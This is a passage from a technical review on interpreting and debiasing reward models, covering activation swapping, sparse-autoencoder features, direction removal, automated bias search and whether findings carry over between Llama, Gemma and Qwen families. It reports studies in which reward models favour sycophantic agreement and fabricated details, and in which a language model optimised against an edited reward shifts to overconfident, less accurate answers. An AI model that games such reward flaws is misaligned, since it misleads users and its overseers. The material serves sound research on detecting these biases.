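In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping the late MLPs had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's MLP had the largest effect, 30.31. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths through the network can compensate for a missing late component but not for a missing early one.

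Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for it. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by about its contribution, as with component 3 in the example. The likely cause is that the library matches tokens by position and copies only the positions that both texts have. If the better answer is longer, its last token keeps its original values. After the last layer, the score depends only on that token, so the measured effect is zero whatever the MLP does.

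The effect in the first layer, a fall of 30, is also suspiciously large. Replacing the whole better answer with the worse one would lower the score by the gap between their scores, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. The much larger fall suggests that mixing the early activations of two different texts produced activations unlike those from any real text.

Contributions and swap effects can disagree, as the three-component example shows, but these six pairs are poor evidence of how often they do in real reward models. A planted-rule testbed allows a fairer test, because the researcher can write hundreds of pairs whose two texts have the same number of tokens and differ in only one or two words, so that every position matches. The researcher can then check the code on the last MLP, whose contribution and swap effect should nearly agree.

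### Very small tests of bias

The library also tests for bias by scoring two versions of an answer that differ in one respect, such as a confident or a hedged tone. It reports the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Nadaf used three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), and one for repetition.

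| Feature | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | 2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

With two pairs, the size of such a number means very little. Differences of −5.5 and −6.5 would give −8.5 only because they happen to be close together. The single repetition pair gave an infinite value. Nadaf warns about this and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature.

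Another test adds a multiple α of a concept's direction *v* to the hidden state and measures the change in score. Skywork's score rose linearly with α for all six concepts tested, and each slope was about 2.9 times the concept's alignment with *w*. If *v* were added near the end of the network, the score would change by α·(w·v), so arithmetic alone would produce this pattern. The slopes may therefore provide little information beyond the alignments. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both directions raised Skywork's score, so they probably contain something besides the concepts they are named after.

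### Features instead of components

A component such as an MLP does many things at once. Sparse autoencoders, which SparseRM used to build a scoring head, offer smaller units. If the autoencoder rebuilds *h* as a sum of feature directions d_i with activities f_i, then

r ≈ Σ f_i · (w·d_i) + constant

A feature with an activity of 3 and w·d_i = 0.2 adds 0.6 to the score. The researcher can compute w·d_i for every feature without running the reward model again.

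The formula is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild *h* perfectly, and even a small error along *w* matters. *IR³* (2026) addresses this by training the autoencoder with an extra penalty on errors in that direction. Reward-lens includes the feature calculation, but Nadaf had not yet run it on either model.

This line of work began in 2024, when Riggs and Brinkmann used sparse autoencoders to interpret preference models. That year, other groups published trained autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training an autoencoder for a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 8 to 24 hours on an A100 chip, so most later studies reuse the published ones.

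A feature that is active whenever an answer contains bold text does not necessarily affect the score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a feature can have a strong statistical link to a behaviour but little effect on it when a researcher edits the feature. Changing the feature and measuring the score is therefore a stronger test than checking when the feature is active.

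### Switching off formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, applied this test to Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Their procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, along with plain copies that had the same words.
2. The researchers ran a reward model on both versions and used Llama 3.1 8B's published autoencoders to turn its hidden states into features.
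3. They picked the ten features that were most strongly and steadily more active in the Markdown versions.
4. When scoring new answers, they set those features to zero, rebuilt the hidden states, and let the network continue.

They used RM-Bench to test six released reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The correct answer has better formatting than the wrong one in the benchmark's easy pairs, the same formatting in its normal pairs, and worse formatting in its hard pairs.

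| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| The same, features off | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| The same, features off | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Average of six | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| The same, features off | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

The unaltered Skywork model does far better when formatting favours the correct answer. This contradicts the negative formatting result in reward-lens, which came from two pairs on a later version of the model.

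Switching off ten features changed the scores in the expected direction and barely affected the normal pairs, so these features account for part of the bias. Most of the bias remained, since the gap between easy and hard pairs only narrowed from 42 points to about 30. The method also worked on a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy on hard pairs rose from 39.1% to 44.8%.

Most of the top 100 formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, counting from zero. One of them was active on the asterisks that mark bold text. But the search covered only the first ten layers, because the published autoencoders worked badly on the reward models' later layers. Formatting may also affect the score in those later layers in ways the search missed.

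Sun and colleagues also tried a method without an autoencoder, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and the Skywork model's bias reversed: it scored 20.8% on easy pairs and 81.5% on hard ones. They conclude that removing such biases requires sparse features. However, the comparison put the simpler method at a disadvantage. Each layer passes its hidden state on to the next, so subtracting the full difference at several layers in a row removes much of the same signal repeatedly.

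### Editing individual neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) whose values at the last token rose or fell with one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When scoring new answers, they fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so that it no longer varied between answers.

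They edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3 8B. The neurons most strongly linked to each feature were mostly in early layers, which agrees with the SteerRM result.

The edits had little effect on accuracy. The table compares FsfairX's results on RewardBench with those of a penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character in the answer.

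| Version | Better answer longer (%) | Better answer shorter (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 |
| Neurons fixed | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 89.7 |

On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, fixing the neurons lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 74.9% in FsfairX and from 90.7% to 89.6% in GRM. The neurons were chosen for their correlation with a feature, and most of them evidently had little influence on how the model scored that feature. Llama 3 8B Instruct did better when trained on the edited GRM's choices, winning 41.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 37.5% when trained on the original GRM's choices.

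### Which biases a linear edit can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited only the last hidden state. To find a bias direction *p*, they averaged the hidden states of answers with a feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed whatever part of each hidden state lay along *p*:

h′ = h − (p·h) · p

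For a reward model with a linear scoring head, this is the same as changing *w*, because

w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p) = (w − (w·p) · p)·h

For example, if *w* = (3, 1) and *p* = (0.6, 0.8), then *w*·*p* = 2.6 and the new weights are (1.44, −1.08), which give a score of zero to anything along *p*. The researcher can make this edit once and leave the network unchanged.

Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a Llama-based model from the research institute Ai2, and an older model based on DeBERTa. To measure the bias against uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, which lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the edit, accuracy dropped by less than 2 points in the four newer models and rose slightly in the older one.

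To test for length bias, they compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with either a short or a long correct answer. The newer models were biased against long answers.

| Reward model | Short correct answer (%) | Long correct answer (%) | Long correct answer, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
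| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The edit closed most of the gap in every model except the last, where the change was not statistically significant. In some models, it also reduced the preference for options in certain positions of a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within one percentage point of the original 70.1%.

Sycophancy was different. All five models often preferred an answer that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, even on questions they otherwise got right. On one set of questions, the edit reduced this in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the AllenAI model, the edit raised agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics problems from 75.6% to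 88.7%.

Fein and colleagues therefore sort biases into two groups. Removing one or a few directions can reduce the "low-complexity" biases, which are length, uncertainty and position. Sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models are "high-complexity" biases, which are hard to reduce this way.

As further evidence, they trained a linear classifier on the hidden states for each bias, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. For length in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the information about length.

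The results for the other group are harder to interpret. For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, and its AUC started at only 0.49 to 0.77. This suggests that the hidden states represent both kinds of agreement similarly, not that agreement takes a complicated form. For style, removing one direction lowered the AUC from 0.850 to 0.534 in the smallest Skywork model, much as it did for the supposedly simple biases. The important factor for sycophancy seems to be whether the unwanted preference shares its direction with a useful one. A researcher could test this with two planted rules, one that rewards all agreement and one that rewards only agreement with correct users.

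An edit to a reward model that works on a fixed set of test answers may still fail in use. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward and a penalty on length. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. The paper proves that scores on fixed test answers can't be used to tell whether an edit removed a bias or shifted the pressure onto another. Researchers also need to examine the answers a language model writes after being optimised against the edited reward, and to measure several features at once.

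### Searching for unknown biases

All these methods start with a feature that the researcher already suspects. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for new features. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score. Another model rewrites answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but a strong chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The method varies and tests the most promising suggestions over several rounds.

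The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten of the 17 held up on unseen prompts.

The strangest finding was a preference for extra spaces between words. It came from questions about politics, where one sampled answer contained a typo.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward score | Judge prefers the version with it (%) |
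|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3 |

The first two features lowered the score, so a search that immediately dropped every failed idea would have missed the third. The preference also appeared for most, but not all, topics that call for ordinary prose. A more worrying bias appeared on questions about made-up events, where adding specific false details raised the score by 2.52 on average.

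To learn what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases by adding a bonus to the scores of answers with a known feature, such as opening with "Sure". The first step often suggested the right feature even when they added a lot of random noise. It worked best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature, and it can't suggest a feature that none of them has.

The search shows what a reward model scores higher but not how it computes the score. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable features with sparse autoencoders and found this less fruitful than the search. The two approaches can still be combined, because a bias such as triple spacing comes with pairs of answers that can be used for tracing.

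### Matching the tool to the testbed

Most of these tools need a single vector *w*. A log-ratio reward doesn't have one, because it subtracts the log-probabilities of two networks with separate output layers. With a yes-or-no question, *w* comes from the existing output layer, and with a head on a frozen model, *w* is trained. In both cases, though, the underlying network is the unchanged starting model.

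Fine-tuning changes the network itself. If the researcher used LoRA, they can run the same answers with the adapter on and off to see which hidden states changed. Swapping activations between the two runs would show which of those changes affect the score. Because both runs use the same text, their tokens match exactly, which avoids the problem with answers of different lengths.

Sun and colleagues suggest that reward training mostly changes the later layers. They found that Llama's published autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well in the first ten layers, but the errors grew by orders of magnitude after that. Some of those reward models started from the instruction-tuned Llama, so instruction tuning may account for part of the change. With a testbed, a researcher can separate the two effects by testing the same autoencoders on the exact model that reward training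 started from.

| Tool | Log-ratio of two models | Yes-or-no question | Head on a frozen model | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto *w* and contributions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping activations | In principle, in one network at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features weighted by *w* | No | Yes, with published autoencoders | Yes, with published autoencoders | Yes, but later layers may need new autoencoders |
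| Removing a direction from *w* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic bias search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with the starting model's network | Shows changes in a model that writes text | Nothing has changed | Nothing has changed | Shows what preference training altered |

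## Testing whether a finding carries over, with inherited values as the case

A result from a testbed may not hold for released reward models, so a researcher has to measure the same property on both to find out. The values that a reward model inherits from its starting model are a good case because Christian and colleagues (2026) measured them on language models, on small reward models they trained themselves, and on ten released reward models.

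### A number that works for every model

The test has five steps:

1. State the finding as one number that the researcher can compute for every model.
2. Fix the prompts and answers before looking at any scores.
3. Write down what would count as failure.
4. Measure the number on the testbed, on small trained reward models and on released ones.
5. Compare the testbed's value with the spread among the released models.

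*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares models by how often each one scores the first kind of answer above the second. The average gap between the two scores would be a poor basis for comparison, because the gaps Nadaf found in ArmoRM were roughly a hundredth the size of those in Skywork's model. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the first kind scores higher, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). A model that scores the first kind higher in 75% of pairs gets log 3, or 1.10, whatever the scale of its scores.

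The number should also measure only one bias. In the same study, leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypes about gender and profession. These opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out when averaged, so the models looked neutral.

Prompts need to be kept the same across models because they can change a result completely. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM picked the morally acceptable of two actions in 39.4% of pairs when every prompt contained the same general question, and in 99.6% when the prompt made clear what kind of answer was wanted. If a researcher uses one prompt for a testbed and another for a released model, the prompts alone could explain a disagreement. It is safer to use many wordings and report how much the result varies between them.

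### An example with invented numbers

Psychologists use "agency" for the pursuit of individual goals and "communion" for relationships with other people. Freedom, success and ability are agency words, while love, family and friendship are communion words. Suppose a researcher suspects that reward models built on language models from family X favour agency more than those built on family Y.

For each prompt that asks for the best thing in the world, the researcher pairs every agency word with every communion word and calculates the percentage of pairs in which the agency word scores higher. This percentage depends only on how a model ranks the words for one prompt, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and the same measure works on a language model's token probabilities. As a control, the researcher repeats the calculation with prompts about the worst thing, where the difference between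 the families should reverse. If a model ranks agency words highly for both kinds of prompt, it is responding to the words rather than the question.

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Measurement | Family X (%) | Family Y (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one starting model per family | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Small trained reward models, average of five seeds | 56 | 44 | 12 |
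| Released reward models, average | 55 | 47 | 8 |

The six released models from family X have values of 49, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 61. The four from family Y have 43, 45, 48 and 52.

Before measuring anything, the researcher set two conditions. The first, on direction, is that randomly regrouping the released models must produce a gap this large no more than 5% of the time. Of the 210 ways to choose which four of the ten models count as family Y, three (1.4%) give a gap of 8 points or more, so the finding meets this condition.

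The second condition is that the gap from a cheap measurement must fall within the 95% confidence interval for the gap among released models, which runs from about 2 to 14 points. The token probabilities fail, with a gap of 24. They show which way each family leans but overstate how far, and both of their values lie outside the range of the released models. The small trained reward models pass with a gap of 12, but the interval is so wide that a gap of 3 would also have passed.

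This calculation treats the ten released models as independent. If shared data and ancestors reduced them to three independent models for X and two for Y, there would be only ten regroupings. Even a perfect separation would then have a probability of 10%, so no result could meet the first condition.

### Ten released reward models

Christian and colleagues (2025) used reward models to rank one-word answers to the "greatest thing" question. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the family of the starting model explained 27% of the variation in how much the token rankings differed between pairs of models.

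Christian and colleagues (2026) measured this using agency and communion words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. They had the same ten models score each word as an answer to their 54 prompts about the best and worst things. For each model and prompt, they computed the median rank of the words in each category. The main text gives the number of words as 263 and an appendix gives it as 162, so the measurement took between roughly 87,000 and 142,000 runs.

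On the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the two families overlap a great deal. If the values followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Llama result would lean further towards agency than a randomly chosen Gemma result about 61% of the time.

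The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns, and here the negative prompts were an important control. On the positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher as both the best and the worst thing, so these differences are poor evidence of values.

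"Llama favours agency" is also true only in comparison with Gemma, because both families of reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

Ten models are a small sample for a claim about model families. Several of the reported p-values are below 0.001, but a test that regroups six Llama and four Gemma models can't give a value below 1 in 210, or about 0.005. The tests must therefore have counted results from different prompts as separate observations. They provide good evidence that these ten models differ, but weaker evidence about the next Llama or Gemma reward model released.

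The Gemma and Llama models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama models have 3 or 8 billion. The fourth Gemma model and the smallest Llama model are both GRMs, which Yang and colleagues trained with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the starting model's ability to write text. Without the GRMs, every Gemma model has 27 billion parameters and every Llama model has 8 billion. The released models alone therefore can't show that family rather than size causes the difference.

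### The same split in the starting models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they came from should have it too. Christian and colleagues tested this with one small model from each family, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the 82 dictionary nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. In the instruction-tuned versions, Llama ranked agency nouns higher by token probability and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The pretrained versions showed the same split, so instruction tuning can't be its only source.

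They also computed the mixture-weighted log-ratio between the two models, with Gemma first and Llama second. Of all the shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. They then compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings.

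The 21 pairings provide less evidence than 21 independent tests would, because they reuse the same ten language models and rest on one prompt and two words. The gap between the words grew with model size, which the researchers take as a sign that the difference may be stronger in larger models. When they compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 and then 1.29. Llama's probability for the word was the same each time, so the increase came from Gemma becoming less likely to write it. That would also happen if larger models simply put almost all their probability on a single answer, which is another possible explanation for the growing gap.

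The table lists what each measurement covered. The direction was the same in all of them, although the gap in the last row shrank with more data.

| Measurement | Models | Prompts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of released reward models | 6 Llama, 4 Gemma | 54 | Dictionary words |
| Token probabilities, instruction-tuned | 1 Llama, 1 Gemma | 54 | 82 nouns |
| Token probabilities, pretrained | 1 Llama, 1 Gemma | 54 | 82 nouns |
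| Log-ratio reward | 7 Llama, 3 Gemma | 1 | "Freedom" and "Love" |
| Newly trained reward models | 1 Llama and 1 Gemma for each dataset | 1 | Dictionary words that are single tokens in both vocabularies |

### What preference training changed

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, starting from instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of about the same size. They trained both in the same way, with LoRA and no regulariser. Llama's reward model still ranked agency words higher than Gemma's did, and Gemma's ranked communion words higher, so the split does not require a difference in size or a regulariser.

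On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed until about the fourth snapshot and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The two models moved towards each other. Gemma's reward model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" lower. Llama's came to rank "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

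This plateau is weak evidence about whether training on new pairs would have narrowed the gap further, because most of the plateau comes from the second pass over the same data. Each step used 16 pairs, so the first pass ended at about step 4,800, shortly after the gap stopped narrowing.

The separate runs on different amounts of data from Unified-Feedback provide better evidence. The gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. The source of the data mattered little. Every run made two passes over its data, so the largest run also had about eight times as many training steps as the smallest, which may have helped narrow the gap. The paper appears to report one run per condition, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

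The researchers found that the gap was still large in GRMs built on Llama and Gemma, which Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This suggests that 100,000 pairs are not always enough to close it. The regulariser is a likely reason, because it is meant to keep the hidden states close to what the language model needs for writing. A direct test would train the same two starting models on the same pairs with and without the regulariser. Until someone runs that test, we can't conclude from the GRMs that inherited values survive six times as much ordinary preference training.

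A reward model built on a third family's model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its distance from Llama's didn't shrink during training on the Skywork pairs. According to the main text, Qwen remained apart from both other families after training on about 100,000 pairs, but the appendix with the detailed results mentions only the gap between Qwen and Llama.

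How strongly inherited values show up in a testbed therefore depends partly on the amount of preference data. A reward model trained on 13,000 pairs will probably show them more strongly than one trained on more. The effect may be stronger still in a frozen starting model or a log-ratio reward, because preference training hasn't changed either.

### How well the cheap measurement predicted the bias

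Token probabilities from two small language models correctly predicted which family of released reward models would lean towards agency. Computing them takes 108 runs, while scoring the released models takes tens of thousands. The prediction held across developers, training data and model sizes, and the controlled runs make a coincidence unlikely.

However, Christian and colleagues had already seen "Love" and "Freedom" at the top of the reward models' rankings when they looked for the same pattern in the language models. The evidence explains this known difference well, but it doesn't show how often the method would correctly predict an unknown one. With two model families and one dimension of value, a guess has an even chance of getting the direction right.

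The study also can't show whether measurements that take little compute predict the size of the bias, because it used a different statistic for almost every kind of model. It reports Cohen's d for the released reward models, an F statistic for the token probabilities and a weighted log-ratio for the 21 pairings. Only the newly trained reward models and the GRMs appear on a common scale. The data and code are public, so a researcher could compute the percentage from the invented example for every model and see whether the token probabilities overestimate the bias.

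The Skywork-Reward-V2 series includes models built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, all trained on the same 26 million pairs, and none of them was among the ten in the study. A researcher could measure the token probabilities of the Llama and Qwen3 starting models, predict from them which reward models will lean towards communion and by how much, and then score the words. The training set is about 245 times as large as the largest that Christian and colleagues used. If the families still differed, ordinary preference data would be a poor way to remove inherited values. If they didn't, the finding would apply mainly to reward models trained on less data.

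No one seems to have independently replicated the agency and communion split so far. The closest study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), looks at language models that write text. It uses a psychological model of polite speech to measure how they balance competing values. In open models, this balance shifted a lot early in preference training, but the starting model and its pretraining data had a lasting effect. The choice of preference data or training method mattered less. Because the study used a different measure and different models, it supports the general idea of inheritance but not the particular claim about Llama and Gemma.

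### Single words and whole answers

In practice, reward models score whole answers, and a preference between words may not carry over. After training, the Qwen reward model gave its highest score to the token "ERCHANTABILITY", a piece of "merchantability", a word common in software licences. Preference data contain few answers like that, so the scores of isolated tokens partly depend on how a model handles unfamiliar input.

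*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a mismatch. Elle, one of Christian's co-authors, used the same one-word prompt to test whether ten released reward models built on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 treat standard American English differently from other dialects, chiefly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Tokens that occur only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occur only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless".

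To test whole texts, Elle gave each reward model the same reasoning problem in both dialects, followed by the same correct answer. The general preference for one dialect disappeared. Scores were higher for the standard version on algorithm problems and for the AAVE version on logic and planning problems, and the dialect that each model favored depended on the kind of problem. All the effects were small (Cohen's d ≤ 0.25).

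Two Ai2 reward models built on versions of Llama 8B also differed in direction. The one built on the pretrained model scored the standard version higher by 0.41 on average, while the one built on the instruction-tuned model scored it lower by 0.19. A testbed built on the pretrained model would therefore have given the wrong direction for the reward model built on the instruction-tuned one.

Both of Elle's tests have weaknesses that could explain part of the mismatch. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score for it may not reflect a preference between dialects. The test with whole texts varies the dialect of the prompt and keeps the answer the same. The Bradley–Terry loss never compares scores across prompts, so a difference in score between two prompts may be arbitrary. A fairer test would keep the prompt fixed and vary the dialect of the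 answer.

The same design would answer the question for agency and communion. A researcher could write pairs of full answers to one prompt, such as advice that stresses independence and advice that stresses family ties, and check whether Llama and Gemma reward models differ in the predicted direction. The strings that Christian and colleagues (2025) found by automated search are a poor substitute for real answers because they are often ungrammatical.

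### When other findings carry over

Inherited values depend on the family of the starting model, and so do some other findings. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in one Skywork reward model and switched off the same features in five other reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. In all five, accuracy improved on the hard pairs, where the correct answer has worse formatting. But accuracy on easy pairs fell further than when the researchers chose features for each model separately. The models seem to share the features but differ in how heavily they weight them.

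*Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested whether a remedy carries over from one model family to another. The method reweights the training pairs to reduce a reward model's formatting bias. The researchers computed the weights once, on Gemma 2 9B, and used them to train other models. The table shows how much accuracy on hard pairs improved with two versions of the weights, and with Sun and colleagues' method using features from the target model's own family.

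| Retrained model | First version (points) | Second version (points) | Switching off features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | +8.3 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +1.9 | +9.2 |

The weights worked well on a smaller Gemma model but had only a slight effect on Llama, even though Llama is close in size to the model they came from. In this case, being in the same model family mattered more than having a similar number of parameters.

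Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested whether findings from a small model held for a larger one of the same family. They used LoRA to train 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of the data. They measured how much the models memorised each preference pair by comparing the probability of ranking it correctly when it was in the training data with the probability when it was not. The models memorised mostly easy pairs, in which people had strongly preferred one answer, and learned to recognise which chatbot had written an answer. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model gave strongly correlated measurements and the same conclusions. This shows that the findings hold across a change of size, but the experiment did not test other model families or training recipes.

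The starting model does not fully determine how sycophantic a reward model is. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models prefer an answer that agrees with a user's suggestion, using only questions that each model got right when there was no suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a correct suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
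| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The last two models are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, yet they differ by 27.5 points on wrong suggestions. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models come from different families but shared a training pipeline, and they differ by only 7.1 points. Size matters too, since the two Qwen-based models are 19.4 points apart. The questions differed somewhat between models because the filter depended on each model's existing knowledge, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 27.5 points.

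A testbed for studying sycophancy should therefore use the same training data and method as the reward models it stands in for, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version may overstate the problem. For studying inherited values, it is more important to use the same family of starting model. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of property is involved can train four small reward models, one for each combination of two starting models and two preference datasets, and see whether changing the starting model or the data affects the measured property more.

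## How far open reward models stand for those that AI companies use

Most comparisons so far have tested reward models that anyone can download on fixed answers. Companies use reward models to train chatbots, whose answers change during training, and some of these reward models have no scoring head. Either difference could prevent a finding from transferring to the companies' models.

### From benchmark scores to training results

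During reinforcement learning, the language model drifts away from the kind of text the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out. Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on fixed answers predict what happens during this training. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

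The benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. The researchers used a version of Tülu 3 8B trained on example answers to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of their choices.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The Tülu model started at 54.1. Above a modest benchmark score, a higher one made little difference. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark brought the Tülu model to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation had reached.

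Some reward models with high scores gave clearly worse results. One group started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model, and another was trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The different starting model did more harm than the different prompts, and changing the drift penalty didn't help.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a pretrained Llama model and a tokenizer, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Llama Instruct was the better choice by benchmark score alone, since the best reward model built on it scored 72.8, compared with 68.2 for the best one built on Tülu.

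The cause of the worse results is unclear. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own starting model. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's answers higher than the others did, even when the training data were the same. A reward model from another lineage might therefore push a language model towards an unfamiliar style, but the researchers didn't test whether this was the cause. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

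### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a language model chooses among complete answers, each with its own adjustable logit. A training step that raises the average reward changes the logit of answer *y* in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the model's answers. If two equally likely answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the average is 1.25 and the better answer's logit rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If they score 1.26 and 1.24, the figure is 0.005. The ranking is the same, but the push is 75 times weaker.

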